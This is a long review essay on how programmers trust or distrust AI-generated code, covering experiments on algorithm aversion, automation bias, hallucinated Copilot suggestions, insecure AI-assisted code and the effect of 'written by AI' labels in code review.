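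Expertise can make people less willing to take advice. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Experienced programmers may do the same, but unlike forecasters, they can check the advice by running the code.

People are generally more willing to use algorithms for objective questions than for questions of taste or moral judgement. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (2024) found that when a decision carried a risk of loss, people also became less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert. If programmers react the same way, they will avoid AI most in the code where a fault would do the most harm. Under the cost model, that can be justified if nobody has a good way to check that code.

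*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. If either condition is missing, they prefer humans. An experiment reported in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) fits this account. The more people believed a source was good at the task, the more they used its advice. Once they had decided to use the advice, whether it came from a human or an AI made little difference.

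If this account is right, few programmers should object to an AI-written sorting function, but more should object to a change that depends on their team's unwritten habits, since that is somewhat like a decision that needs tailoring. However, the meta-analysis wasn't designed to test this, and few of the experiments in this literature involve code.

### An experiment with Copilot's code

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in programming, reported in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*. *Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) accepted the design in January 2025. According to BISE's *Registered Reports*, reviewers judge such designs before the researchers collect any data. This makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The final sample was 542 people in the United States who said they could program.

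According to the preregistered plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, each participant did three short Python tasks, and each task had the same steps:

1. The participant read the task and wrote some code.
2. The participant saw Copilot's code for the same task and could revise their own.
3. The participant learned what percentage of a set of hidden tests their code and Copilot's code had passed.

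The first task was a warm-up in which everyone saw good code. In the second, one group saw code that passed the tests, and the other saw code containing a hallucination. In the third, everyone saw good code again. This let the researchers measure how people treated a faulty suggestion and how they treated the next good one.

In the plan's example, the task is to remove table rows with missing values in the relevant columns. The good code lists five columns, including `Revenue` and `Competitors`. The faulty code adds `Location`, `Industry` and `Sector`, which the table doesn't contain. Participants could see a picture of the data, so an attentive one could have noticed the problem before submitting anything.

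#### Measuring how much advice people take

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the "judge" and Copilot as the adviser. The usual measure of how much the advice counted is the weight of advice, which is also the measure behind Logg's 45% and 30%:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

In Leffrang's example, a person first answers 40, is advised 50 and settles on 42. They moved 2 of the 10 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.2. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

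Code has no number line, so the researchers planned to measure the distance between two pieces of code in three ways and average the results. The first, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The second compares which words occur and how often. The third uses a language model to estimate how far apart the texts are in meaning. (The plan writes "sim", for similarity, in its formula, but ignoring the advice gives zero only if the term stands for a distance.)

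All three are rough measures of adopting code. Suppose `Sector` is an invented column and a participant goes through these versions:

- first attempt: `data.dropna()`
- Copilot's code: `data.dropna(subset=['Revenue','Sector'])`
- final answer: `data.dropna(subset=['Revenue'])`

The participant kept the useful part of Copilot's code and removed the faulty part, as a good reviewer should. By Levenshtein distance, they made 18 of the 27 edits that separate their first attempt from Copilot's code. Their weight of advice is therefore 0.67, so they appear to have taken two thirds of a piece of bad advice.

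The formula also measures how far people moved but not in which direction, so someone who ignores Copilot but rewrites their own code after spotting a bug will appear to have taken advice. Renaming every variable changes a lot of text but not what the program does, while changing `<` to `<=` can decide whether it works. The plan partly deals with this by repeating the analysis with test results as the outcome, which would show whether people ended up with working code.

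#### What the experiment found

The group that saw the hallucinated columns took less advice on that task and also on the next one, where Copilot's code was good. OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, an AI vendor's summary of the published article, reports a reduction of 5.6% on the faulty task and 9.4% on the next. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

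If the two figures are comparable, the hallucination reduced people's reliance on the next suggestion, which was sound, more than on the faulty one. This may be because participants saw the test results only after submitting their final code. Some of them probably didn't know about the invented columns until it was too late to reject them, so they could be more cautious only on the next task, where the code was sound.

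Calling the second drop algorithm aversion would be a mistake. By the third task, one group had seen Copilot fail one task out of two and the other had not seen it fail, so the two groups could reasonably expect different things. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a colleague who made up the same three columns.

The study focused mainly on AI literacy, the ability to judge AI critically and use it well, which participants reported in a questionnaire. Leffrang and colleagues found that programmers with more AI literacy took less advice. The difference was largest when the advice was bad, so these programmers avoided some faulty code, but they also used less of the sound code. In their plan, the researchers had predicted that AI-literate programmers would be more willing than others to take good advice after a failure.

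The researchers measured AI literacy and did not assign it, so the people with more of it may have differed in other ways. The planned controls for coding skill, attitudes to AI and trust help with this. But people who know a lot about AI may also have become reluctant to copy its code in general, and researchers can't easily separate this from better judgement with a questionnaire.

A much smaller study suggests that success also changes trust. *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) followed 27 novices using Copilot. Those who went along with the AI more performed better, and those who performed better trusted it more afterwards. The study did not show that trust beforehand affected how much they went along with the AI, but with 27 people it could easily have missed a real effect.

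### Blaming the model for missing context

Leffrang and colleagues use correspondence bias to explain why one set of invented column names would put people off the next piece of code. Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character or ability while underestimating the effect of their situation. In the experiment, Copilot could read the participant's code but not the data file, so it produced the column names that seemed most likely given the code. The participant saw only that the names were wrong, and might conclude that Copilot was bad at programming.

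The plan gives three ways this can happen:

- The programmer may not know that Copilot can't see the file.
- They may have expected it to be almost perfect, so that any failure looks like a serious defect.
- They may form a bad impression at once and never go back to correct it, even when the next suggestion is good.

The plan also cites an earlier study of workplace software in which employees blamed the software or another adviser for 74% of critical incidents. That figure alone doesn't show bias, since software often fails.

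The participants' own explanations give this account some support. In OwnYourAI, people with high AI literacy more often wrote that the AI hadn't known the variable names. Those with low literacy more often blamed its poor learning or its weak grasp of the programming language, or couldn't explain the error at all. However, the researchers asked for these explanations after the last task, so they may partly be after-the-fact justifications.

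The theory behind the plan also treats the missing file as a complete explanation of the error, but Copilot could have left a placeholder for the column names or added a comment saying they were guesses. Filling gaps with made-up details and presenting them as fact is a property of the tool, and Dasu and colleagues found that some models invent far more than others. A programmer who thinks a bit less of Copilot after this failure isn't necessarily making a mistake, though that leaves the question of how much less they should think of it.

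### How much one failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the answer for a simple case. Suppose a developer expects a share e of an AI's changes to be faulty, and that this belief is worth as much as having seen n earlier changes. If the next change is faulty, the new estimate is:

(ne + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

This just adds one fault to the earlier faults and one change to the earlier changes. For a developer who starts by expecting 10% of changes to be faulty, the effect of one failure depends heavily on n:

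| Earlier evidence, in changes | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | 10% | 10.4% |

A newcomer who is put off by an early failure may therefore be reasoning quite well. In the earlier example with 20 hours per fault, the limit for merging changes unread was a fault rate of 15%. One failure pushes a developer's estimate past that limit if their earlier evidence is worth fewer than 17 changes. A developer who has seen 200 changes should hardly react to one failure, and deleting the next change because of it would be an overreaction.

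By the same formula, a developer who started with an estimate of 10% must see nine sound changes in a row after the failure to return to 10%, whatever the value of n. A developer who stops using the tool, or deletes its changes unread, never sees those nine changes, so their estimate stays where the failure left it, even if they were just unlucky. Excessive distrust can therefore last indefinitely, whereas excessive trust tends to lead to faults that eventually correct it, at least when somebody notices them.

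The table assumes that every failure is equally informative, and this is where the cause of the error comes in. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is reliable, with 5% of its ordinary changes faulty, and a 20% chance that it is unreliable, with 30% faulty. Together these also give an expected fault rate of 10%. What the developer should expect of the next ordinary change depends on what kind of failure they have just seen:

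- **An ordinary failure.** An unreliable tool is six times as likely to produce one. The chance that the tool is unreliable rises from 20% to 60%, and the expected fault rate doubles to 20%.
- **A failure from missing context that any tool would have produced.** It says nothing about which kind of tool this is, so the expected fault rate stays at 10%.
- **A failure from missing context that an unreliable tool is twice as likely to produce.** The chance that the tool is unreliable rises to 33%, and the expected fault rate to about 13%.

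Leffrang and colleagues describe something close to the middle case. The last case seems more realistic for the invented columns, because a better tool would have guessed less often or marked its guesses. In that case, a programmer is justified in trusting Copilot slightly less in general and much less when it writes code for a file it can't access. Deleting its next sorting function because of the error would be generalising too widely.

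Even so, participants in the original forecasting experiments who had seen the model outperform the human had no good reason to choose the human over it. It was reasonable for them to think less of the model after its errors, but it had still forecast better than the human.

### Do warnings and lessons help?

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether warning people about AI helps them judge its advice. The study had 61 participants in a laboratory and 70 online, who sorted images without help in a first session and with AI advice in a second. Some classified geometric shapes according to rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The "AI" was a mock-up, so the researchers could control when it was wrong, and they made its advice much worse for part of the second session. Some participants read neutral instructions,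 while others were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice.

The sceptical instruction did not improve performance and seems to have made it worse. In Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, Peters says that it had hardly any influence on how people used the advice. The evidence that it failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. People didn't need the instruction to notice that something was wrong, since the university reports that their trust fell as the advice got worse and did not fully return when it improved. (The paper's abstract mentions a rise in trust after the decline in quality, which would fit a partial recovery.)

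The researchers excluded computer science students because they might have seen through the mock-up, and nobody in the experiment could run a test. Telling people to review an image more carefully doesn't give them any new information about it. A programmer given the same instruction can run the code, so a warning might work better in software if it leads to more testing.

Lessons about AI have had a similar problem. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly divided final-year high-school students in Estonia into two groups, one of which read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. According to the University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, the lesson did not significantly reduce the students' acceptance of wrong recommendations, but it did make them reject more of the correct ones.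 In signal detection theory, this looks more like a stricter threshold for accepting recommendations than a better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones, though a stricter threshold would normally lead students to reject more of the wrong ones too.

A single short text is a weak test of education, and other interventions have had better results. The plan for the Copilot experiment cites two. In a study by Chiang and Yin, a tutorial on machine learning reduced people's over-reliance on a model when they could outperform it. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, people who had read about AI handed 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it, and they performed better on average because the AI was mostly right. So teaching people about AI can make them rely on it less or more, and either can help, depending on how good the AI is compared with the person.

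Warnings may disappoint partly because they can make people more sceptical without getting them to check anything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on tools such as service chatbots and medical assistants, distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. According to the review, people using these tools are usually trying to finish a task and rarely ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. People who become sceptical but don't check may ignore their doubt, or act on it by rejecting an answer that a quick check would have confirmed.

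For the invented columns, a warning such as "Copilot can't see your data file, so compare its column names with the real ones" is more useful than "be sceptical of AI code" because it gives the programmer a specific check. The check takes less than a minute and would have caught the fault, and the warning gives no reason to reject code that uses the right names. Neither Peters and Scharlau nor the Estonian study tested a warning this specific, so their results shouldn't discourage a team from trying one.

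## Why faulty AI code gets accepted

To measure how often people accept faulty code, researchers give them advice or code with known faults and count how many faults they miss. Asking developers isn't enough, because those who keep faulty code usually don't know at the time that it's faulty.

### Omission and commission errors

In their cockpit studies, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. A commission error is following the aid despite other information showing that it is wrong. In one simulated flight, a warning system reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not show, and pilots shut the engine down.

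The students in Skitka's flying task made both errors. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who flew without an aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following its wrong directives about two thirds of the time even though the gauges contradicted them.

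For a programmer, an omission error would be merging a change with a security hole because the tests passed and the AI reviewer left no comment. A commission error would be merging the checkout change that rounds tax once per order, even though a specification on the same screen requires rounding per item.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both errors by where people direct their attention. People with several tasks check a usually reliable system less and spend the time on the other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they check even less. When the system does fail, they may not look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. The review found this effect mainly when other tasks competed for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

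Under the cost model, it is sensible to check a reliable system less often when checking takes more time than it saves. The attention account fits a developer who supervises three agents while answering messages, but it explains less about a person who sits down to judge one piece of code. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were in that second position, and they still missed about half of the faults.

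### A wrong assertion that nine in ten people accepted

Kaufman and Murali gave their 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, short Python functions with assertions that a language model had written. Participants spent about two minutes on each question, so most weren't just clicking through. One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion for it, where `ret` is the function's result:

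```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The last condition in the assertion only checks that a value appears once in the result, although it looks as if it removes repeats. The assertion goes through the first list item by item, finds 1 twice and expects [1, 1], so it raises an error when the function gives the right answer. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong.

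Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones (d′ ≈ 0.62, c ≈ 0.33). With that d′, someone shown a correct and an incorrect assertion side by side would pick out the incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Participants' tendency to accept assertions affected which mistakes they made much more than how many. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have correctly judged 62% of each kind of assertion, correct and incorrect, almost exactly their actual average. As a group, they accepted incorrect assertions and also rejected 26% of the correct ones.

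Results for individual functions differed widely. The table gives the share of people who accepted each assertion for four of the 26 functions.

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, people could hardly tell the two assertions apart. They accepted nearly everything for `common`, which on its own would suggest that these programmers trust AI too much, and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`, which on its own would suggest that they trust it too little. However, the researchers singled out these functions partly for their extreme results, and only about 14 people on average judged each assertion.

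To find out how people reached their judgements, the researchers had ten more developers think aloud. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` left out the requirement that the numbers be integers, and developers noticed this by comparing the assertion with the description. The same comparison doesn't work for `common`, because its incorrect assertion has a part that seems to deal with each requirement.

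An input such as [1, 1, 2] would have exposed the fault, but developers mostly looked for such inputs after they had become suspicious. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through a failing example, usually to confirm that judgement. Developers may therefore accept faulty code that looks right because they don't look for an input that would expose the fault.

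No participants judged the same assertions presented as a colleague's work, so the experiment can't show that AI authorship made people careless. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, but also that finding a logical error may be harder than confirming that there is none. If the second explanation is right, many of these false acceptances may not have been automation bias.

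The functions were also short, and older OpenAI models wrote the assertions. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on longer code. That seems plausible when people only read the code, but developers can also run a whole program, and an assertion has more logic per line than most code.

### Explanations that reassure

Some assertions in the experiment came with a plain-English comment. The comment matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments did not measurably improve people's accuracy.

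Comments that left out a condition did the most harm. People were less accurate with them than with exact comments. They were also less accurate than with no comment (54% compared with 63%), though the paper presents this second gap only as an informal observation. Yet they were more confident than without a comment (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99).

For the correct assertion about `common`, the incomplete comment said that the result is sorted and contains elements from both lists, but not that each element appears once. Everything in the comment is true, so a reader who compares it with the function's description will find that the two agree. The reader may then feel that they have checked the code, although they have only compared two English texts. The comments also took time to read, and people spent about 112 seconds on an assertion with an incomplete comment, compared with 94 seconds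 on one without a comment.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify. A comment on `common` such as "try this with a list that contains 1 twice" would have given readers a way to check the code, but the experiment didn't include such comments.

### Trust and bad advice

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, found a much stronger tendency towards acceptance. They asked 432 students on computing courses to predict the output of 14 short pieces of Python. For each one, a chatbot recommended an answer and gave its reasoning. The researchers had written these recommendations in advance and made six of them misleading.

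Students followed 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2% of the correct ones. These averages give a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 1.5. The students were therefore slightly better than Kaufman and Murali's programmers at telling good advice from bad, but needed far stronger signs of a fault before rejecting anything. They responded appropriately to 62% of the recommendations, that is, they accepted a correct one or rejected a misleading one, compared with 57% for someone who accepted everything unread.

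The results may differ because accepting the chatbot's answer saved the students more work. They no longer had to work out the output themselves, whereas the programmers in the other experiment had to judge the assertion either way. The students were probably also less skilled.

Students who trusted the chatbot more responded appropriately to its advice less often, with a correlation of −0.42. Pitts and colleagues suggest that these students were worse at telling correct recommendations from misleading ones, but they may just have been more willing to accept any advice. Nearly everyone accepted nearly all the correct advice, so the score mostly reflects how much bad advice a student rejected. A student who accepted advice more readily would therefore score lower even without being worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers also measured trust after the task, so noticing the chatbot's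 mistakes may have lowered students' trust, rather than lower trust helping them notice mistakes.

Students' self-rated programming knowledge and AI literacy had no measurable correlation with appropriate reliance. AI-literate students did better than others when they trusted the chatbot little, but this advantage disappeared among students who trusted it a lot.

### Copilot compared with a human partner

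In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied whether programmers examine an AI's suggestions less than a person's. They recorded 19 computer science students adding functions to a small password manager. Twelve worked in pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with an early version of GitHub Copilot. The researchers divided what the students said into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge.

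An episode ended in "trust" if the student accepted a contribution without fully understanding it. This happened in 28% of the episodes with Copilot and 12% of those with a human partner. One student didn't know whether a line that saves changes to the database was needed and decided, "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right."

The percentages make the difference in trust look larger than it was, because pairs had about 35 episodes per session and students using Copilot had about 18. Pairs had more partly because a partner can answer quick questions, which this version of Copilot could not easily do. Pairs had about four trusting episodes per session and Copilot users about five. The difference in understanding was larger, with about 22 episodes per session ending in somebody fully understanding the code for pairs and about 10 for Copilot users.

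Welter and colleagues measured understanding, not whether the accepted code was faulty. The database did need the line that the student accepted on trust, and Copilot's suggestions reminded several students to add it elsewhere. There were only seven Copilot sessions, so a few unusually trusting people could account for much of the result.

### Saving the effort of checking

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou, Saghi and colleagues watched 14 student and professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each. One was building a web dashboard and did not want to deal with HTML, the language that describes web pages. He asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reviewing it. When it failed, he switched to another AI tool and kept pasting in code until, seven minutes later, a version ran without errors.

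Running each version may have been faster than reading it, and it exposed the faults that produced an error. But the developer stopped at the first version that ran, so he would have kept any fault that produced no error. Another developer pasted in code for a page's appearance while unsure whether it would work. The code overwrote the existing styles and broke the page, and he used ChatGPT again to repair it.

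The researchers classed 19% of the developers' 808 AI-related actions as favouring a quick result over a good one, and 13% as preferring a suggestion because it came from an automated source. These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of what the developer was thinking. Developers later undid 29% of all their AI-related actions, but only 22% of those in the automated-source group. The study can't show whether the rate was lower because these suggestions were better than average or because the developers hadn't found the faults by the end of the session.

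Skipping a check can also lead someone to discard a good answer. One developer got a bad reply from ChatGPT while debugging and became sceptical of its later ones. When it gave the correct answer, he dismissed it because ChatGPT seemed to be "just providing the same thing again".

Kaufman and Murali's timings also suggest that catching faults takes effort. People who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. People judging correct assertions took about the same time whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a fault may have spent the extra time confirming a suspicion that those who accepted it never had, so another 26 seconds might not have helped the second group.

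### Security holes and false confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, a widely cited early study, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 had no AI. The group with AI wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of that group wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the database, compared with 7% of the group without AI.

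The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it look. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 7% is one person. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

One participant's session shows how a person can test code and still miss a fault. The assistant's code for signing a message failed because it didn't import a library it needed. The participant worked this out from the error message, added the import, wrote tests and submitted the code when it passed them. The code signed messages, but insecurely, and the tests didn't check security.

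On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Some judged the code by how it looked. One participant, asked about trusting the AI, answered, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." Calling an established library is usually good practice, but some of the libraries the assistant chose had documentation warning that they were insecure.

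Later experiments, which used different tools and tasks from the original, mostly haven't found that AI makes code less secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 91% of those with Copilot got their code to work, compared with 45% of those without. Nobody wrote fully secure code, with or without Copilot.

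Everyone failed that standard, so it can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed. The individual mistakes are more informative, and they were about equally common with and without Copilot. On the easier task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot used an outdated encryption protocol or left the version unspecified, as did 18 of the 22 with it.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) assigned 159 developers to a free version of Google's Gemini, a paid version or no AI. The security of their code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Mousavi and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. Sandoval and colleagues found that AI raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues found that it improved security on complex problems and made no significant difference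 on simple ones.

Studies have found false confidence more consistently than harm to security, but people show it without AI too. Mousavi's participants recognised their code as insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who overrates the security of AI code may overrate the security of their own code just as much.

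Few of them looked for problems, although they knew the researchers would assess security. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to best practices for security. It corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocols, but only 42% of the failures to check the identity of the server the code was connecting to. It neither fixed nor mentioned several of the faults in the harder task. Developers could have caught some faults with a one-sentence request, but they would have been wrong to take the reply as proof that the code was safe.

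### Code that the programmer can't evaluate

Some people accept AI code because they don't know enough to judge it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software students at the University of Victoria as they designed and built web applications in teams over a semester, in a course that encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students during the project and held focus groups with eight teams at the end.

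Many students began with unfamiliar languages and tools and felt that the deadlines were too tight. Some described a cycle that started there:

1. They had AI set up the basic structure of the program, often without noticing that this settled important design decisions.
2. They kept adding AI-written code that they could not follow.
3. When errors appeared, they couldn't find the cause, so they asked the AI to fix its own code.
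4. Each fix could produce a new error, and they couldn't tell whether they were getting closer to a working program.

Some students tried to check one model's answer by asking another. One got similar answers from both. Another found that the second model solved the problem at once, but still couldn't work out the cause. When a moderator asked what they did with information they couldn't validate, one student answered, "I would try to keep going," and another said, "Cross your fingers," while four others nodded.

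One student said nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. That is fairly reasonable for people with a deadline and no way to check. Automation bias means following the AI instead of making a check that the person could have made, and these students often couldn't have made one. They could have asked a teammate or a teacher, but one said time pressure was the main reason for asking the AI instead.

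The study can't show how common this was. Cassee and colleagues say they could not count the students who stopped judging the AI's output, and the focus groups left out teams that had serious conflicts or members who didn't contribute. The students were also explaining their behaviour after the fact.

General programming experience may matter less than knowledge of the particular technology. Nearly all the students were confident in their programming at the start of the course. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, neither experience nor Python skill predicted accuracy. In Perry's study, people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, while those without it copied 25%. That task was in JavaScript, and one participant who was weak in the language said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." The evidence is mixed, though, because the Gemini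 study found that general experience improved security.

Some of the Victoria students regained control after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. They used the extra time to learn the tools, edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code, and had it work in steps small enough to test. One student gave the AI only tasks they already knew how to do, so they could catch its mistakes and tell it to fix them. This protects against faulty code, but the student gets no help from the AI with anything they haven't learned yet.

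## Whether the label "written by AI" changes how code is judged

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, but they might have done the same if a colleague had written them. To find out how much the source matters, researchers show people identical code and change only the source label, a notice that an AI wrote the code or helped write it.

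Suppose half the reviewers at the online shop saw a colleague's name on the tax change and the other half saw the name of a coding agent. If the two groups' judgments differed by more than chance would produce, the quality of the code couldn't explain it, because both groups saw the same change. This comparison is close to what the definition of algorithm aversion requires, which is a difference between how people treat a machine and how they treat a human. It also tests the label alone, because the reviewers haven't just seen the AI make an error.

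A difference in judgments between the two labels still wouldn't prove that the reviewers were unfair. A reviewer might correctly believe that 10% of colleagues' changes and 20% of the AI's are faulty, but be unable to tell from reading a change whether it is one of them. In the earlier example with 20 hours per fault, discarding a change takes less time than merging it once the risk of a fault passes 15%. The reviewer should therefore merge the change if a colleague wrote it and discard it if the AI did.

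The label should matter less when reviewers have better evidence about the code. If the same change passes the good test suite from the cost model, the risk that it is faulty falls to about 1% if a colleague wrote it and 2.5% if the AI did, so the reviewer should keep it in both cases. A label effect is therefore stronger evidence of aversion when reviewers can check the code properly. In the two experiments described in most detail below, reviewers could only read the code.

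### Studies that found a penalty

In three earlier findings, people thought less of work, or of its author, when the work was labeled as involving a machine. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these findings hold among programmers who use AI all the time.

The oldest study dates from 2020, before language models wrote much code. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests labeled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. Students accepted the machine's pull requests slightly less often. They also acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. The "machine" was described as an automated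 repair tool that worked without a human, and students at the time had fairly good reasons to doubt such a tool.

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers evaluated Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, with or without AI. According to the researchers' article in Machine Learning Times, 1,026 engineers from one company took part. They rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

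Butler and colleagues found that reviewers rated authors who used AI lower than those who did not, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (d = −0.31). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen author who used AI would be rated below a randomly chosen author who did not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Nearly all of the difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46); among those who had, d was −0.02.

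This suggests that the penalty would disappear if everyone used AI, but the engineers had chosen for themselves whether to adopt it. Those who already thought AI was for weak programmers may have avoided it, and making them use it might not change their minds.

The ratings measure how competent the engineer seems, rather than how much reviewers trust the code. Solving a hard problem is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if an AI helped, because the AI may have done the hard part. A reviewer can reasonably give the engineer less credit and still merge the code, so a lower competence rating doesn't show that reviewers are averse to AI code.

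The third finding comes from outside programming. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran thirteen preregistered experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who didn't, even when they had used it only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann expect it to last as AI spreads, although the figures for AI adopters suggest the opposite.

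### The Microsoft experiment

Butler and colleagues tested these predictions on 447 software engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed four short code changes, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three of the changes contained planted faults.

The researchers varied the supposed author's job title, which was either Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer, and the last sentence of the message describing the change, which stated either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that they had not. Every participant saw all four combinations, one per change, and the researchers shuffled which combination went with which code. Participants then rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence and laziness.

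The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. It lowered perceived competence by 0.034 on the study's standardised scale (d = −0.07), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. It raised ratings of the code itself by 0.019 on the three changes with planted faults, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On the same scale, the penalty in Gai's study would be about −0.28. The Microsoft data rule out an average penalty that large, but not one a little under half that size.

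Seniority did affect ratings. Participants rated the same code 0.148 higher when its author had the title Principal rather than Level 1, and they rated the author 0.178 higher on competence. They considered junior authors' code lower in quality, less readable and less secure. The title did not measurably change how many comments they left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. As with AI, some of the gap in ratings may reflect a reasonable guess from experience, since principal engineers probably write better code on average.

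#### Did reviewers notice the label?

The AI sentence couldn't have affected participants who overlooked it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they never asked participants whether they had seen it. The only evidence is indirect. Among the reviews with written feedback at the end, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label reported AI use, compared with 7 of 236 when the label denied it. Some participants clearly noticed the sentence, but many others may have noticed it without commenting.

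If only 40% of participants noticed the sentence, and they penalised the author as heavily as in Gai's study, the average penalty across all participants would be about −0.11. This is inside the confidence interval, so the result can't rule out that scenario.

The comparison with seniority isn't quite fair either, because the author's job title was more prominent than the AI label. The title stayed at the top of the screen next to a name and picture, while the AI sentence appeared once, in the description of the change. The first question after each review also asked for the author's level, just before the participant rated the code, and nothing similar drew attention to AI. The experiment shows that a label can bias reviewers at Microsoft, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored an equally prominent AI label.

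#### Why there was no penalty

One of the two explanations Butler and colleagues offer is that using AI is normal at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used it to generate code and 81.2% to review code. At the company Gai studied, only 41% had adopted it.

The numbers fit this explanation well. If we apply the d of −0.46 to the 2.2% of Microsoft participants who never generated code with AI, and the −0.02 to everyone else, the predicted penalty is about −0.03, which an experiment of this size couldn't distinguish from zero. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that non-adopters are simply people who dislike AI users, because a company where almost everyone has adopted AI presumably includes many who were once reluctant. But the two companies differ in many other ways, including country and culture, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools.

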